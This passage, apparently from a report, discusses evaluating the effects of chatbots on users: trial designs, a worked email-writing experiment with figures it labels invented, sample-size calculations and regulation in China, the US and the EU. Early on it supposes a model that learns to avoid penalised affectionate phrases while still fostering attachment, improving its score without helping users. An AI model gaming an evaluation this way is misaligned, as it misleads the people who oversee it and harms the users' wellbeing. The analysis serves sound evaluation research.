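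Attachment may also not rise steadily with warmth. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, it peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so a lower warmth score doesn't necessarily mean less attachment.

Training can completely break the link between a model's score and its effect on users. Morrin and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. If a developer penalises phrases such as "I care about you", the model may learn to ask intimate questions instead. Its score would then improve while its users became just as attached. Keeping some test conversations secret helps to show whether a model has merely learned the published examples. *EUDAIMONIA* does this, and Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also did best on the secret conversations, so their progress is not limited to the published messages. But the secret conversations are scored by the same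 rules, and a model can follow those rules everywhere without being any better for its users.

The 18 in the formula is the most serious problem for judging the chat form. A chatbot that never flattered anyone would get full marks, yet its users would still average 18 on the dependence scale. Part of that score would exist without any chatbot, and part might come from chatting itself. If people who read the same words on a page averaged 12, the chat form would account for the other six points. Only a trial that included page readers could show how much harm the chat form causes even when a chatbot gets full marks.

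## Evaluations that measure people

A company could compare chat users not only with page readers but also with people who use the same model in a word processor, on a search page, or through an agent, a program that completes a whole task with little supervision. For any of these comparisons, it has to decide what people will do, what to measure and who should take part. In their paper on interaction harms, Ibrahim and colleagues propose a principle for each decision.

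### Tasks, measures and participants

The task in a test should reflect what people want from AI and how they work with it. Some people hand over a whole job, such as planning a marketing campaign. Others write a document themselves and let the model suggest edits, or take turns with it on the same draft. Some split the work, for example by having the model make the charts while they write the analysis, and some chat with no particular goal. A chat window allows all of these, while a "rewrite" button allows very few.

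A trial that restricts everyone to one narrow task can miss some effects of the chat form. Ghosh and colleagues argue that someone who opens a chatbot for homework help can gradually start confiding in it, because both happen in the same window. A homework trial that blocked other topics could not detect this change.

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracing the suspected path from the model's behaviour to its effect on the person before choosing measures. They distinguish changes in what people think and feel, changes in what they do, and the quality of the work they produce with the model. Questionnaires can measure some of these, such as how much people regret a decision. Researchers can also measure behaviour, such as how often people revise a draft or follow the model's advice. The quality of work done with the model is a poor measure of deskilling, since the Turkish pupils did better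 with the plain chatbot and then worse without it.

The third principle is to involve people in a way that suits the question. Experiments with live participants can establish causes but are expensive. Chat logs contain real behaviour, including rare events, but seldom show what caused it. Simulated users are useful in situations too dangerous for volunteers, but they tend to portray marginalised groups as more uniform than they are.

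Live experiments also raise an ethical problem, because they could cause the harm that researchers want to understand. Nobody should try to make lonely teenagers attached to a chatbot for a study. It is easier to justify giving volunteers a plainer form of the help they already get.

### Designs that could detect a form effect

| Design | What it can show | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
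| Offer one model as a chat, document tool, search page or agent | Whether the form changes outcomes | Building several equally good products | Whether the form or the changed words caused the difference |
| Give random users a feature, such as voice, months after others | What the feature adds | Delaying a launch for some users | Features that everyone already has |
| Regularly take the chat away from random users for a few weeks | How established users manage without it | Paying people to stop | People who refuse to stop, and effects that outlast the break |
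| Test unaided skill before and after months of use | Whether people lose a skill or fail to gain one | Long follow-up and supervised tests | The cause, unless researchers assign the tools at random |
| Record which sources people open | Whether people check answers | Monitoring people's browsers | Checks by phone, in books or from memory |
| Link consenting users' logs to repeated surveys | Who changes, and after what kind of use | Years of upkeep and data protection | People who decline, and causes |

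Withdrawal experiments usually remove the model along with the chat. To isolate the effect of the chat form, a company could remove the chat window for some users but keep the model's other features, such as buttons and summaries. These users would still have help with their spreadsheets and recipes, so any change in their social lives would be less likely to come from losing that help.

If researchers plant errors to see who checks sources, they should plant them both in subjects the participants know well and in subjects they don't. Ghosh and colleagues describe people who catch a chatbot's mistakes in their own field but go on trusting it in others. For example, a nurse might check every dose a chatbot gives her but accept whatever it tells her about her pension.

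### A trial with two forms and two behaviours

Suppose researchers want to know whether chatbots make people worse at writing difficult emails. They recruit 2,000 office workers who write several such emails a week. At the start, each person writes three without AI, for instance to refuse a colleague's leave request, tell a client that work will be late and complain to a supplier.

The researchers then randomly assign each person one of four tools to use for twelve weeks. All four run the same model. Two are chats, and two are panels in the email program, where people choose a purpose and press a button. In one chat and one panel, the model writes the whole email. In the other two tools, it only comments on a draft the person has written. People use the tools for their own emails, which makes the study realistic.

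A week after losing the tool, everyone writes three new emails in a supervised session. The delay gives people time to get over the annoyance of losing the tool. Graders mark the emails out of 100 without knowing which tool each person had. The researchers also record how many emails people handed over to the tool and how often they asked a colleague for advice. They ask whether anyone tried to use the tool less and failed.

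Everyone averaged 60 at the start, and these are the final averages:

| What the model does (all figures invented) | Chat | Email panel |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the email | 54 | 58 |
| Comments on the person's draft | 63 | 64 |

The researchers can calculate three kinds of effect from these four cells:

- The form effect is 54 − 58 = −4 when the model writes the email and 63 − 64 = −1 when it comments. The average is −2.5.
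- The content effect of writing the email instead of commenting is 54 − 63 = −9 in the chat and 58 − 64 = −6 in the panel. The average is −7.5.
- The interaction is −4 − (−1) = −3. The chat costs people three more points when the model does the writing than when it comments.

In this example, the model's behaviour matters more than the form. The company could keep the chat and avoid most of the loss by having the model comment instead. If people had lost four points with the chat in both rows, switching behaviours would not have reduced the form effect.

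People whose chatbot wrote their emails finished six points below the starting score of 60, so they appear to have lost some skill. But they might have scored lower on any second test because they were tired. With a fifth group that worked without AI, the researchers could measure how much scores change anyway and calculate the access effect.

The form effect in this trial includes the effect of any differences in the text that chat and panel users read. Chat users can ask for another version, so they may also read more drafts than panel users do. To separate the effect of the chat form from the effect of the text, the researchers could add one practice email a week that is the same for everybody, and show some panel users exactly the text that a chat user received for it. If those panel users learned as much from the text as the chat user did, a gap elsewhere in the trial would more likely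 come from differences in the text than from the chat form.

### How many people such a trial needs

The sample size depends mainly on the smallest effect that the researchers want to detect. Let d be that effect in standard deviations. For a comparison between two equal groups, the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. A study needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large.

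Testing people at the start lets researchers adjust for differences that existed before the study. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.7, this adjustment leaves 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 of the variance in final scores, so researchers need about half as many people.

| Effect, in standard deviations | People per group | With a starting score correlated at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 800 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 200 |
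| 0.30 | 175 | 90 |

The two-week break from AI had an effect of about 0.10 on loneliness, small enough that a trial with 90 people per group could easily miss it.

Detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average form effect of the same size, because the interaction's standard error is twice as large for the same number of people. The average form effect compares everyone who had a chat with everyone who had a panel. The interaction is the difference between two such comparisons, each based on half the people.

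Suppose that scores in the email trial have a standard deviation of 15 points, so that the three-point interaction is 0.20 standard deviations. Detecting it takes about 785 people in each of the four cells, or 400 with the starting test. At 400 per cell, the trial needs 1,600 people, and the researchers have to recruit 2,000 if a fifth drop out.

The same 1,600 people would be enough to detect an average form effect of 0.10, or 1.5 points. Within a single row of the table, though, the researchers would be comparing 400 people with 400, and the smallest effect they could reliably detect would be about 0.14, or two points. They would probably find the four-point loss when the model writes the emails and miss the one-point loss when it comments. Failing to detect the second effect would not show that it was zero.

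Zhao and colleagues offered participants $22.25 for completing all the surveys, plus bonuses for going without AI, so two people, one from each group, cost about $130. At that rate, 800 pairs would cost about $104,000. Staff and software would add to that, but the total would still be small for a company with a billion users.

Recruitment may be harder. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to enrol 625, partly because participants had to be willing to give up AI. The email trial would probably lose fewer people during screening, since nobody has to do without help.

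Testing Postman's claim about people who don't use a technology would take many more participants, because researchers would have to assign whole schools or towns, and pupils in the same school tend to resemble each other. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools, a trial with 100 pupils per school needs 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as many pupils as one that assigns pupils individually. The 200 per group in the table would become about 2,180, or 22 schools per group.

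Even a large trial is poorly suited to studying rare, serious harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 2,000 people would contain about two cases, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the chat form had caused them. Incident reports and large sets of logs are better for finding such cases.

### Dropout, other chatbots and new models

People may leave a trial because of the tool they got. In the email trial, weak writers might give up on a tool that only comments, because they still have to do the writing. Suppose 25% of the group with the commenting tool leave, compared with 15% of the group whose model writes for them, and the extra leavers would have scored ten points below the rest. The commenting group's average would then be about 1.2 points too high. Paying everyone the same amount for finishing would help, as would still testing people who had stopped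 using the tool.

Participants can also use another chatbot on their phones. If 30% of the panel users do so and get the full effect of a chat, a form effect of 0.20 shrinks to 0.14, and the researchers need about twice as many people to detect it. The researchers can ask participants whether they did this, but dropping everyone who admits it would be risky because those people may already have been the keenest on chatting.

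Experiments that compare people with and without AI need volunteers who can go without it, and Zhao and colleagues expect non-users to become scarce. Comparing different forms of AI avoids this problem because every participant gets AI. But years of earlier use could still hide an effect if participants had already lost writing skill before the starting test. Researchers could look for newer users, such as pupils at schools about to introduce a chatbot, and randomly choose which schools get it first.

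A developer may release a new model before a twelve-week trial has recruited its participants and marked their emails. The trial remains a reasonable guide if a text test shows that the new model writes and comments much as the old one did. A standing panel of volunteers would also shorten the next trial, because their starting scores would already be on file. It is a bigger problem if the product changes form, for example if the chatbot starts reading the inbox and sending replies by itself.

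### Who holds the records

Developers usually have the most complete records of how people use their chatbots. Researchers outside the companies can use public collections of conversations such as WildChat and ShareGPT, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that these are self-selected and may not represent ordinary use. The collections also don't include follow-up surveys of the same people.

A panel of consenting users could fill that gap without giving researchers every conversation. The company might send only the number of messages, the time of day and whether the user opened a source, with a code linking these data to each person's surveys. About three quarters of the people who answered the follow-up survey after the break from AI agreed to share such usage data. That is encouraging, but the other quarter may have had more to hide or just cared more about privacy.

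Counts alone don't show whether a conversation is about homework or a breakup. The company could have a model label the topics and send researchers only the labels, but the researchers would then have to trust the labelling. Conversations also contain information about people who never agreed to take part. A man who tells a chatbot about his brother, for example, cannot consent on his brother's behalf.

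A company that controls the data can also choose which results to publish. If it tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference by luck, which could make the product look harmful or beneficial. The result would be more believable if the company registered the main outcome in advance and gave independent researchers the data.

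### What companies have to measure by law

China has the most direct rules on dependence. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Work assistants, educational services and tools that answer factual questions are outside their scope if they don't involve such interaction, so the rules would not apply to most uses that could cause deskilling.

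Providers must not make dependence a goal of the service, and must warn users who show signs of it. They must also remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. They must carry out a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered or 100,000 monthly users.

According to a Japanese translation of the full text, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the assessment must cover the number of users, their ages, how long they use the service, safeguards, complaints and the handling of users in extreme distress. There is a general item for other important matters, but no item requires the provider to find out whether the service made people more dependent or lonelier, and hours of use are a poor measure of either.

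An earlier draft went somewhat further, with instructions to assess users' emotions and level of dependence while protecting their privacy (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Even those assessments would have measured a user's condition but not the chatbot's effect on it, since the user could have been just as dependent on something else before.

Some US states require companies to count their responses to crises. From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Operators must also remind minors every three hours to take a break. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it limits the annual report to the referral count and the operator's procedures (California Legislature, *CA SB243*).

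Oregon also requires companies to report crisis referrals. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* welcomes this as a way to measure the real-world impact of the safeguards. The count will show whether companies refer anyone at all. But it could double because of more users, better detection or more despair, and it would not show which.

The European Commission (2025) has a voluntary code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The code's examples of suitable methods include surveys about effects on people and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves what people can do. Because these are only examples, a company can sign the code without running a trial on loneliness or skill.

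Signatories to the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider public mental health when they look for other risks. But a risk counts under the code only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A harm that came purely from talking to a machine would presumably arise with much weaker chatbots too, as it may have with ELIZA. A company could therefore argue that the code doesn't cover such a harm.

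The EU's Digital Services Act may prove more useful. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the act, the first AI chatbot to get such a designation. Under Article 34 (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2022), OpenAI will have to assess risks that include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, both every year and before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article doesn't prescribe an experiment, so a written analysis might be enough.

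It is also unclear whether the duty covers the chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat could still count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess. If regulators disagree, the act would apply most clearly to the search function.

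The duties apply from January 2027. Approved researchers will then be able to request data from OpenAI to study these risks, which could improve their access to records. They would still need users' consent to link those records to surveys, and they could not assign anyone to a different form without the company's help.

None of these rules requires a developer to compare chat with another form before release. Some developers have taken part in experiments on people. OpenAI worked with MIT on the 28-day trial, which used ChatGPT after its release, and a mostly Google DeepMind team checked its AnthroBench test with human participants. The scores in OpenAI's system cards can't show whether the company also runs unpublished trials of users' skill or dependence.

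OpenAI already runs live experiments that compare new models with old ones. It could ask consenting users in each group to complete a short survey and a task without AI help before and after the experiment. If some of those users got the new model as a document tool and others got it as a chat, the experiment could also measure the effect of the chat form itself.
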